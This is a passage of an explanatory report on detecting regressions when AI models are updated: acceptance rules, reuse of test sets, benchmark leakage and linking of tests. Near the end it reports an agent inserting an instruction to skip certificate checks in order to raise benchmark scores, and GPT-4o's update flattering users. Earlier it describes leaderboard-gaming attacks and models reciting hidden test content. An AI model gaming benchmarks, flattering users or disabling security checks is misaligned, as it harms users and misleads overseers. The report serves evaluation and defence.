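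Hamm and Zhang then tried settings that would be practical for more teams, with 100 items per category and a required gain of two standard errors. These settings are too lax for the theorems to give useful limits. The table shows the results when conflict between abilities was strongest. A large loss means that some ability fell more than 20 points below its starting score at some point during the run. The ranges cover three kinds of simulated system.

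| Rule | Runs with a large loss | Final gain in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any rise in the average | 40–98% | 19–44 points |
| Required gain only | 25–82% | 10–35 points |
| Required gain, and tolerance against the previous version | 20–58% | 8–35 points |
| Required gain, and tolerance against the starting version | Under 1% | 2–31 points |
| Required gain, and tolerance against the best so far | Under 1% | 2–23 points |

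The previous-version baseline became less safe as the runs went on. In one kind of system, 15% of runs with this baseline had a large loss after 100 proposed updates, and 58% had one after 300 updates. With a fixed baseline, the share stayed at or below 1%.

In the simulations, keeping the previous version as the baseline and accepting no measured loss prevented large losses, but it also rejected many good updates because of noise. With moderate conflict, the average rose by 8, 53 and 3 points in the three kinds of system under this rule. With a five-point tolerance against the starting version, it rose by 46, 58 and 16 points and large losses were about as rare, so a fixed baseline allows a larger tolerance.

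### The rule with a language model

Hamm and Zhang also tested the rules on a real model, Qwen3-4B. They changed its prompt, the written instructions it receives, without changing its weights. The six categories were sums, products, greatest common divisors, least common multiples, counting animals' legs, and simple geometry. They gave one copy of the model some of the current prompt's failures, and it wrote a revised prompt. The rule being tested then determined whether the revision replaced the current prompt. They repeated this 50 times per run. The starting prompt scored 39% on average.

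| Rule | Runs with a large loss | Final gain in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any rise in the average | 7 of 15 | 44 points |
| Required gain only | 6 of 15 | 40 points |
| Tolerance against the previous version | 0 of 15 | 34 points |
| Tolerance against the starting version | 0 of 15 | 37 points |
| Tolerance against the best so far | 0 of 15 | 34 points |

Without a check on each category, 13 of 30 runs had a large loss at some point, compared with none of 30 with either fixed baseline. In one run, a new prompt raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%, a loss that someone watching only the average would have missed.

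Later revisions repaired all 13 losses before the runs ended, but by then each bad prompt had been in use for 1 to 21 of the 50 rounds. Comparing only the first and last prompts would have missed all 13. This matters for any system whose users receive every accepted version.

The experiment has limitations. Each rule with a category check accepted only about four or five revisions per run, too few for losses against the previous version to build up, so the evidence against using that version as the baseline comes from the proof and the simulations. Hamm and Zhang also chose the tasks because they conflicted. Of 100 proposed revisions, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than five points. Leg counting started at 15%, so it could not have fallen by 20 points under any rule.

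A second experiment tested the required gain without a tolerance. It used 50 items per category and 100 proposed revisions. The starting prompt already scored 78%, so real improvements were hard to find.

| Required gain | Runs in which the average fell by more than two points | Revisions accepted per run | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 12.0 | 3.7 points |
| One standard error | 0 of 10 | 3.9 | 3.4 points |
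| Two standard errors | 0 of 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 points |

When no minimum gain was required, 54 of the 120 accepted revisions brought no improvement on a separate test. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error prevented the falls in score while keeping almost all of the overall improvement. With the stricter requirement, most of that improvement was lost, and two of the ten runs accepted no revisions. A team whose model is already good therefore benefits from requiring a modest gain, but requiring a large one can stop the model from improving.

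The theorems cover any kind of change, including further training, because the proof uses only the scores, not how the team produced the new version. The experimental results may transfer less well to further training. The model that revised the prompts saw failures from all six categories in every round, which probably helped it repair earlier damage. Further training on legal documents gives a model no such feedback about geometry, so a loss in its weights could last much longer.

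### Limiting the share of harmful updates

Some statistical rules try to keep the chance of accepting even one harmful update low over the whole run. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that this makes them too cautious, and propose limiting the proportion of accepted updates that are harmful. An update counts as harmful if it lowers the true average by at least $\varepsilon$, which here stands for a tolerance. If a run accepts $R$ updates and $F$ of them are harmful, the method, called TRUST, guarantees that

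$$\operatorname{E}\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right]\le q .$$

Gao and colleagues set $q$ to 30% and $\varepsilon$ to ten points. The method uses the same kind of betting as Li's test for grader drift. The gambler again starts with one unit, but here bets that the new version is not harmful. The update passes if the gambler's money reaches a threshold before the test items run out.

The threshold falls as the run accepts more updates. If the method divides its 30% allowance equally over 30 proposed updates, the first one needs 100 units. After three acceptances, the next needs only 25, because one mistake among four accepted updates is a smaller share than one mistake out of one. In the full method, a language model reads the history and assigns more of the allowance to updates it judges promising. The guarantee holds even if the model judges wrongly, but it depends on an assumption about how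 much reusing test items inflates the scores.

The method was tried on agents that revise their prompts, memory and workflow without changing the underlying model's weights. The experiments used three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of each combination. The table averages the results over the six combinations. The harmful share here counts every accepted update that brought no improvement on a separate test, which is a stricter standard than the guarantee uses.

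| Rule | Accepted updates without improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: accept any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE: limit the chance of error in each decision | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| SGM-H: limit the chance of any error in the run | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST: limit the share of harmful updates | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

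TRUST accepted far fewer bad updates than the greedy rule and still finished slightly ahead of it on average, although the greedy rule gained more in two of the six combinations. PACE made even fewer mistakes than TRUST but accepted fewer improvements.

These figures are encouraging for a team that cares about the average, but they provide little information about individual abilities because the method tests one overall score. The method also applies its tolerance to each update separately, using the previous version as the baseline. Five accepted updates could therefore each lower the average by nine points, a total of 45, without any of them counting as harmful. Nothing close to this happened in the experiments, where the largest fall within a run averaged only 0.05 points, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

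### The case against strict rules

Rejecting an update also deprives users of the improvement and may waste months of training. A strict test can accept few updates or none. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of SGM, which tries to avoid accepting any harmful update in an entire run. One version accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all the runs.

A per-task tolerance can have the same effect when it is small compared with the noise. Suppose an anchor set has twenty tasks of 1,000 questions each, and an update changes 11.5% of the results on every task without changing any ability. With a tolerance of two points on the measured fall, nearly half of these harmless updates would fail on at least one task. With three points, only about 5% would. A team should measure the noise before it chooses the tolerance, and if it can't accept a true loss of three points, it needs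 more questions per task.

Some improvements require a temporary loss, and a rule that forbids the loss also blocks the improvement, however accurate the measurement. Hamm and Zhang use the term "premature fixed point" for a version from which no proposed update can pass. In one of their simulated systems with the strongest conflict, the rule rejected every update when it used the starting-version baseline, even with perfect measurement. Stricter baselines make this more likely, since any update that passes with the best-so-far baseline would also pass with the starting-version baseline.

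Evidence is mixed on whether cautious rules improve final performance. Hamm and Zhang cite Hu and Tang, who found that the statistical rules they tested did no better over whole runs than accepting any update with a higher score. They also cite Wang and colleagues, whose rule, SAGE, ended with higher scores than simple acceptance in all 20 settings tested. In Hamm and Zhang's own experiments, protecting each category lowered the final average. The strongest reason for a per-task tolerance is that some losses are unacceptable whatever happens to the average, so strict tolerances make sense only for tasks where such losses could occur.

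Strict acceptance rules may also do more harm in further training than the results for agents suggest. TRUST accepted only about one in seven real improvements and still did well, because the agent kept proposing new ones. A team that trains a large model a few times a year would lose too much progress by discarding six of every seven good updates. It has more reason to run a larger test, or to repair the update by mixing in old data, before rejecting it.

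A team can also release a model that fails a check, as long as it treats the release as an exception. It should record the loss, the reason for accepting it and the person who approved it. It should also keep the old baseline. If the team lowers the baseline to match the new score, later reports won't show the loss, and the next update can add to it unnoticed. If the team can keep both versions running, customers who depend on the damaged ability can stay on the old one.

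### What regulators ask of updated models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for companies whose models pose systemic risks. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that a change has seriously weakened this explanation. The code gives the example of further post-training that materially alters what the model can do or tends to do. If a company makes such a change deliberately and plans to release the updated model, it must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before the release, although it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

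Between full assessments, companies run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at points they choose in advance based on time, the amount of training computation, or the stage of development. An anchor set would suit these evaluations, and its results could help a company judge whether a change is material. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them.

The code is voluntary. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission could begin to enforce for these models in August 2026.

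The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval for future changes before making them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a plan that describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

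The FDA's more detailed guidance of December 2024 divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing updates. It is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Such a plan would be a natural place for a team with an anchor set to write down the tasks, baseline and tolerance before training starts.

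## Reusing and replacing the test set

The acceptance rules in the previous section work only if a score on the anchor set is a fair estimate of the model's ability. The estimate becomes less fair the longer a team uses the same items. Each time the team picks a version by its score, it favours versions that happen to suit those items. The items can also get into new training data, and the team may design its training to protect exactly the tasks it tests. Anchor scores can then fall less than the model's abilities do, so the test can miss forgetting.

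### Choosing versions by their scores

Suppose a team trains 20 candidate updates and tests them all on the same 1,000 questions. None of them changes the model's true accuracy, but each changes about 100 answers by chance, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A candidate's measured accuracy will then typically differ from the baseline by about one point. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than the baseline. If all 20 candidates had really lost 1.5 points, the best one would still look slightly better than the baseline, and the team would probably release it.

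*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of false improvements. One is picking the best of several candidates, and another is testing in many rounds, because each round is a new chance of error. Both would occur even if the team wrote new questions every time. The third, adaptive dependence, comes only from reusing questions. Later candidates build on what the team learned from earlier scores, so they gradually come to fit those particular questions.

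This can happen without anyone seeing a question. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and its organiser reports the total score of any answer sheet. Someone submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 71%, although its author knows nothing about the subject and would get about 50% on new questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. A team that keeps every change that raises its test score does something similar, though more slowly and by accident.

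Hamm and Zhang measured the effect with a model that revises its own prompt. Each run had 100 decisions to accept or reject a revision, and a revision was accepted if it raised the average score on one small, fixed set of items. When writing revisions, the model saw failures from that set in half of the runs and failures on separate items in the other half. The overstatement is the gain on the fixed set minus the gain on a large separate test.

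| Items per category | Editor saw the items | Overstated gain | Gain on the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 0.068 | 0.378 |
| 10 | No | 0.046 | 0.425 |
| 40 | Yes | 0.008 | 0.406 |
| 40 | No | 0.011 | 0.442 |

With ten items per category, the fixed set overstated the gain by 6.8 percentage points when the editor saw the items and by 4.6 when it did not. Hiding the items removed only about a third of the error, so most of it came from repeatedly choosing prompts using the same set. With 40 items per category, the overstatement was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment had 20 runs of each kind and changed only prompts. Further training can fit a visible set much more closely because it can store the answers in the weights.

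### Releasing only the decision

The search for a remedy began with two papers from 2015. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that publishes a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best so far. Competitors learn very little from their other entries, so they have little information they could use to fit later entries to the test set. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed methods for reusing a holdout set, which is data that nobody trains on. Hamm and Zhang credit both papers and apply the idea to model updates. In their method, whoever runs the test tells the people training the model only "accept" or "reject".

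The items can then influence the next candidate only through the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is limited. If a team makes $T$ decisions and replaces the items after $k_{\max}$ acceptances, there are at most $(T+1)^{k_{\max}}$ lists. Hamm and Zhang apply Hoeffding's inequality to every version that could arise under any of them. With $n$ items in each of $K$ categories and $m$ versions scored per decision, every measured score is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

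$$\varepsilon_{\text{reuse}}=\sqrt{\frac{k_{\max}\ln(T+1)+\ln(2KmT/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. In words, the possible error grows with the number of accepted updates and shrinks with the number of items. Rejected updates matter much less, because they enter only through a logarithm. The next table applies the formula to 100 decisions with six categories, two versions per decision and a 1% chance of any error in the whole run.

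| How the team tests | Items per category over the whole run | Largest error in a score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 new items for every decision | 500,000 | 3.5 points |
| One set, replaced after 1 acceptance | 5,000 per set | 4.1 points |
| One set, replaced after 5 acceptances | 5,000 per set | 6.0 points |
| One set, replaced after 20 acceptances | 5,000 per set | 10.2 points |

Reusing a single set of about 14,300 items per category for up to five acceptances would limit the error to 3.5 points, which otherwise takes half a million items. Teams that train large models make far fewer decisions. Twelve decisions can produce only $2^{12}$, or 4,096, different lists. Counting those directly limits the error to 4.3 points with 5,000 items per category, compared with 3.2 points when each decision uses new items. As with the earlier limits from Hoeffding's inequality, actual errors are usually much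 smaller.

Sun and colleagues use the same count of possible histories in a method called REUSE, which limits the chance of accepting even one false improvement in a run. This makes the test very strict. Suppose a team allows a 5% chance of error over the whole run, tests one candidate at a time, and has accepted three of the first nine. The error allowance for the tenth is about one in 3.7 million. On 1,000 questions of which 11.5% change, the method would reliably detect only improvements of about six points or more. With 10,000 questions, it could reliably detect improvements of about two points or more.

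In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest growing on a plot of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. With other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. With REUSE, every accepted change brought a real improvement, and the final programs scored within 0.04 points of those from the best alternative rule. As with TRUST, strictness did little harm here, because the model could propose up to eight changes per round.

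The guarantee fails if the people training the model learn anything else about the items. The diagnosis described earlier breaks this condition because it requires reading lost items to find the cause of a drop. A team therefore can't use the same items for diagnosis and for a decision that relies on the guarantee.

### Why separate task scores reveal more

In practice, reuse has often done less harm than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites studies that rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures. Absolute scores shifted, but newer models largely kept their gains over older ones. An analysis of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly respond to clear new records, so they behave as if they were using the Ladder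 even when the leaderboard shows every score.

Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores, because a model can be the best in many ways. They prove that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$. Once the number of criteria is comparable to $\log k$, it has to grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

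They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the random-answer trick. Each submission was a rule that sent each question to one of two models at random. The attacker then used the leaderboard's feedback to choose which submissions to combine into a final rule. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, 48.5% of attacks produced a final rule that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The rate was 95.2% when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. On one of the benchmarks, HELM Lite, the rate went from 0.8% to 99.2%.

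The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any team makes by training a large model. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, an anchor set is a test with many criteria. A team can protect each task and avoid most of the leakage if whoever runs the test checks every score privately and releases only a single decision.

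### Test items in the training data

Leakage more usually means that the test items themselves end up in the training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for it in four public base models, the kind that other teams adapt. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. One reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

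| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average over 20 tests | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE's average falls from first place to last. The final column is a harsh estimate, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. The method also can't prove that a test hasn't leaked, since a model may have memorised an item without reciting it. CapTrack includes both HumanEval and GSM8K, so a team that uses public tests as anchors could be measuring memorisation in some models.

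Leaked items can hide forgetting. Suppose a model scores 80% on an anchor task, and an update lowers its real ability to 70%. If the new training data contained 30% of the items and the model now gets all of those right, its score will be 79%. Most tolerances would allow this one-point drop, even though the real loss is ten points.

They can also cause a false alarm. If the baseline had memorised items, further training may erase those memories and leave the skill intact. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that fine-tuning could lower scores on a mathematics test by overwriting memorised problems, and points out that such a drop may be good news. Its models had at most 344 million weights. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted benchmark answers into a model's training text. The benefit to its scores grew with the number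 of repetitions and faded with further training, though it was still detectable after much more text for answers repeated 144 times.

An update can introduce leakage that the baseline didn't have. Qin and colleagues tested two versions of the Kimi model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks have hidden tests. They counted the tasks on which a model, while working, stated a rule found only in the hidden tests. Out of 63 tasks, Kimi K3 did this on one and the later K3.1 Pro on nine. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them. Another task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't give the vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

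Anchor tasks may be especially likely to appear in training data, because an anchor set consists largely of items that the baseline already solves, and these tend to be easy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear there word for word, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

The first defence is to search the training data for test items. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found 44 exact copies of training items among 1,194 test questions and removed them. Exact matching misses reworded copies, which *FictionalQA* (2025) notes can also inflate scores. It also misses test questions that share a source with the training data. Security benchmarks, for example, often draw on the same public records as security training sets. Before generating training examples from such records for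 a cybersecurity model, *MiST* (2026) removed the ones behind the test questions.

A team that can't search the training data can check for leakage by testing the model on altered items. On 89 familiar programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% in their original form and 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so a gap in one model doesn't prove leakage. Comparing the updated model with the baseline is more informative. If the baseline does equally well on original and altered items, but the updated model holds its score on the originals and does worse on the altered ones, the team should suspect that the originals have leaked.

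### Rehearsing the tested tasks

A team that knows its anchor tasks will try to protect them, for example by mixing similar examples into the training data. If this replay protects only those tasks, the anchor scores will stay high while other abilities decline, even if no test item has leaked.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) tested whether replaying some tasks also protects others. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and used some of the training examples to replay up to four earlier tasks: general knowledge, school mathematics, reading questions and sentence completion. Four other tasks, on science, common sense and word problems, were not replayed. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that the model got wrong after training.

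| Training data | Forgotten on the replay tasks | Forgotten on the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions only | 3.68% | 5.74% |
| With replay of one randomly chosen task | 3.02% | 5.00% |
| With stored examples of all four tasks | 2.26% | 3.82% |
| With the model's own answers for all four tasks | 2.03% | 3.52% |

Replay reduced forgetting on both the rehearsed and the held-out tasks, by 45% in one group and 39% in the other. With replay, the model still forgot more on the held-out tasks (3.52%) than on the rehearsed ones (2.03%), as the last row shows. But the first row shows that the held-out tasks were already more vulnerable without replay, so this gap isn't evidence that replay protects only the tasks it covers. The results are averages over two training runs and exclude one held-out task because the model had solved too few of its items. Replay also took the place of medical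 examples, and the gain on medical questions shrank from 1.17 to 0.49 points.

A second experiment gives better evidence that narrow rehearsal can mislead. The same model learned to classify opinions in C-STANCE, a test with three possible answers. Without replay, its accuracy on the held-out tasks fell by an average of 4.34 points. Replaying one earlier task only reduced the fall to 3.99 points, but when all four were replayed, average accuracy rose by about one point. Someone using only the general-knowledge test MMLU as an anchor would have missed the damage under single-task replay, because the MMLU score rose from 64.3% to 64.9% while the score on the science test ARC-Challenge fell from 87.7% to 81.0%.

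Rehearsing anchor tasks is sensible, because the aim is to keep the abilities they test. But the scores on those tasks then measure how well rehearsal protected those abilities, and a team can't assume it protected others equally well. The team also needs to test the model on tasks that played no part in choosing the replay data, as Cho and colleagues did.

### A working set and a sealed set

Dividing the anchor set into a working set and a sealed set remedies all three problems. The team uses the working set freely to compare checkpoints, adjust the training and read lost items, but uses the sealed set only for the final decision on an update. Both should cover the same abilities, and the sealed set should also include tasks excluded from rehearsal.

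Chen and colleagues made a similar division for Thomson. Their development tests were the reduced CapTrack tests they ran during training, which used only about 10–15% of each benchmark's examples. At the end they ran a broader group of tests. The two groups shared no coding benchmarks. The development tests included HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short programming problems, while the final coding tests were SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model has to repair real software or work in a command line.

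In the development tests, coding had already fallen by 2.92% after one stage of preference tuning. In the final tests, the score on Terminal-Bench was 48.3%, compared with 54.0% for the original model. The two results may not reflect the same loss. A related model that had been through only the value-adjustment step scored 47.7%, which suggests that this step caused the damage. Terminal-Bench also has only 89 tasks, so the fall amounts to about five tasks.

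Thomson's final tests were not fully separate from the development tests. GSM8K, MATH and MMLU-Pro appear in both groups, and for two other benchmarks the final tests reused the development examples. All of these benchmarks are public, so the original Qwen model could have been trained on them before Chen and colleagues started. Separating development tests from final tests prevents a team from fitting its own decisions to the final tests, but only private items can prevent leakage from elsewhere.

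A sealed test set needs a keeper who does not train the model. The keeper runs the test, searches new training data for the test items, and records every use. If the items must be sent to another company's model for grading, the keeper should first check that the company won't store them or train on them.

It is hard to keep separate examples for choosing checkpoints and for reporting results when a test set is small. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* split most of its test sets this way, but its tool-use test had only 97 examples, and scores on questions drawn from the training data predicted performance on that test poorly. For tool use alone, the paper chose checkpoints using the same examples on which it reported results.

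When an update fails on the sealed set, the team should first look for the cause in the working set. If it finds nothing there, the keeper can open the sealed items, but those items then join the working set and the team needs new sealed ones. Comparing scores on the two sets can also show whether the team has fitted its training to the working set. Suppose the working score falls by half a point and the sealed score by three points, with 1,000 questions in each set and 11.5% of items changing. The gap of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 1.5, so one such result is only weak evidence of fitting. The same gap after several updates would mean that the team has probably fitted its training to the working set.

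Hamm and Zhang's bound suggests replacing the sealed set after a fixed number of acceptances. Known leakage is a reason to replace it sooner. Even a secret test can become less useful with age. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half could no longer separate the best models. This was more common among older benchmarks. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

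### Linking an old test to a new one

New items are rarely exactly as difficult as the old ones, so a lower score on a new test may not mean that the model got worse. The simplest solution is to run the baseline model on the new test too, which a team can do at any time if it has kept that model's weights.

The old model may be unavailable, for example if another company ran it and has since withdrawn it. The team can then use a method from educational testing called linking. It keeps some items in both tests, and uses them to separate a change in the model from a change in difficulty. Suppose the old and new tests have 500 items each, of which 100 are the same:

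| | 100 shared items | 400 other items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model on the old test | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| New model on the new test | 78% | 73% | 74% |

The total score fell by six points, but the score on the shared items fell by only two. Much of the difference must come from harder new questions.

Item response theory, introduced earlier for choosing items, turns this into an estimate. With $a=1$, the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. Treat the items in each group as equally difficult and set the difficulty of the shared ones to zero. The old model's ability is then $\ln(0.80/0.20)=1.39$ and the new model's is $\ln(0.78/0.22)=1.27$. The new model got 73% of the new items right, which corresponds to a difference of 0.99, so their difficulty is $1.27-0.99$, or about 0.27 before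 rounding. The old model would have answered

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.39-0.27)}}\approx 75\%$$

of them correctly. Together with its 80% on the shared items, this gives an estimated 76.2% on the whole new test. The estimated regression is therefore 2.2 points, from 76.2% to 74%, and not six.

This estimate uses only the 100 shared items. If the two models' results differ on 11.5% of them, the standard error of the two-point fall is 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with no loss or with a large one. Running the old model on all 500 new items would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

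The shared items also have to represent the whole test. If the update damaged the model's French and few of the shared items are in French, the calculation will make the new French questions look harder than they are. Some shared items may have leaked, since they have been in use the longest. If the new model had memorised ten of the 22 it would otherwise have missed, its shared score would be 88%, and it would seem to have improved. Test designers therefore look for shared items whose results have moved differently from the rest, and drop any that no longer seem comparable. This is difficult with a language model, because an item whose results move differently may have leaked or may reflect real forgetting. *Rethinking Evaluation for Agents That Never Stop Learning*, a working note by jbarnes850, proposes linking for constantly renewed tests but leaves open whether linking works when the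 agent itself keeps changing.

A program can write the new items for some tasks. Hamm and Zhang's arithmetic questions came from generators, which can produce fresh numbers at the same settings. Average difficulty then changes only by chance, so linking is unnecessary. The method works better for arithmetic than for legal advice, and it offers little protection if the team trains on questions from the same generator.

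### What renewal costs

After a renewal, the team can list lost and gained items between an old result and a new one only for the items that both tests share. It also has to measure any fixed baseline again on the new test. As with a new grader, the team shouldn't plot scores from the two tests on one line of a chart unless it has linked them.

Some items should stay in the working set permanently, such as tasks that customers perform every day and past safety failures that must not return. Reusing them is fine as long as nobody treats their scores as evidence about other abilities.

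A team can renew the rest gradually. If it replaces a fifth of the items each year, consecutive tests share 80% of their items, but tests five years apart share none. Linking those tests takes a chain of five yearly comparisons, and the errors accumulate. If each comparison has an independent standard error of one point, the whole chain has a standard error of 2.2 points. The team can avoid the chain by running the original model on the newest test, provided it has kept the model, its settings and software that can still run it.

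## Losses that a fixed test set does not show

Even a carefully renewed anchor set gives evidence only about the abilities it samples. Adding more items to the existing tasks doesn't change that. Hamm and Zhang's theorems likewise cover only the categories a team has chosen to score.

Suppose users depend on 100 separate abilities, the anchor set covers 40 of them, and an update damages three at random. The chance that all three are among the untested 60 is about 21%. That chance may be higher if the team rehearsed the tested abilities during training. A broader task list helps, but nobody can list every ability in advance.

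Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which benchmark scores did not measure the damage. One AI agent was rewriting another to improve those scores. Some tasks used self-signed security certificates, which programs normally reject, so the first agent added a permanent instruction to the second to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks outside the benchmark, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. A test of whether the code runs would probably not reveal this, since a program usually works just as well without the check.

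### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

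A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

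The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual review:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of skills, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers despite their unease.

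The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn those ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

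OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trial has good results. It planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, and to announce subtle updates as well as major ones.

The new tests should help against another update that makes the model flatter users, but they can't catch a behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Taking testers' doubts seriously might catch it, though it would also delay some harmless changes. A team can make those doubts easier to weigh by showing testers unlabelled answers from both versions and asking which version seems worse. If there were no real difference, nine or more of ten testers would independently pick the update as worse only about 1% of the time, so such a result is unlikely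 to be luck.

### A habit that lowered no score

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a stranger case of unmeasured change, in which its models had begun to use goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No drop in a test score pointed to the cause. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked for a count, but the pattern became obvious only some versions later.

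ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures came from a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without the personality, and some of the answers that mentioned goblins ended up in later training data. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, because its training started before OpenAI found the cause.

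The goblin habit is something the model gained rather than an ability it lost. It is mostly harmless, but emergent misalignment shows that harmful habits can also spread beyond the training that produced them. A team could look for such changes in the anchor answers it already has by comparing how often each word or phrase appears in the baseline's answers and in the updated model's. This requires no answer key, and the team doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. Detecting changes in very rare words would take many more answers than most anchor sets produce, and word counts will miss changes in judgement that don't affect vocabulary.

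### Failures in the service around the model

Users can get worse answers even if nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that delivered Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, which translates code for a particular chip, and sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

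Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations were noisy and didn't show the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

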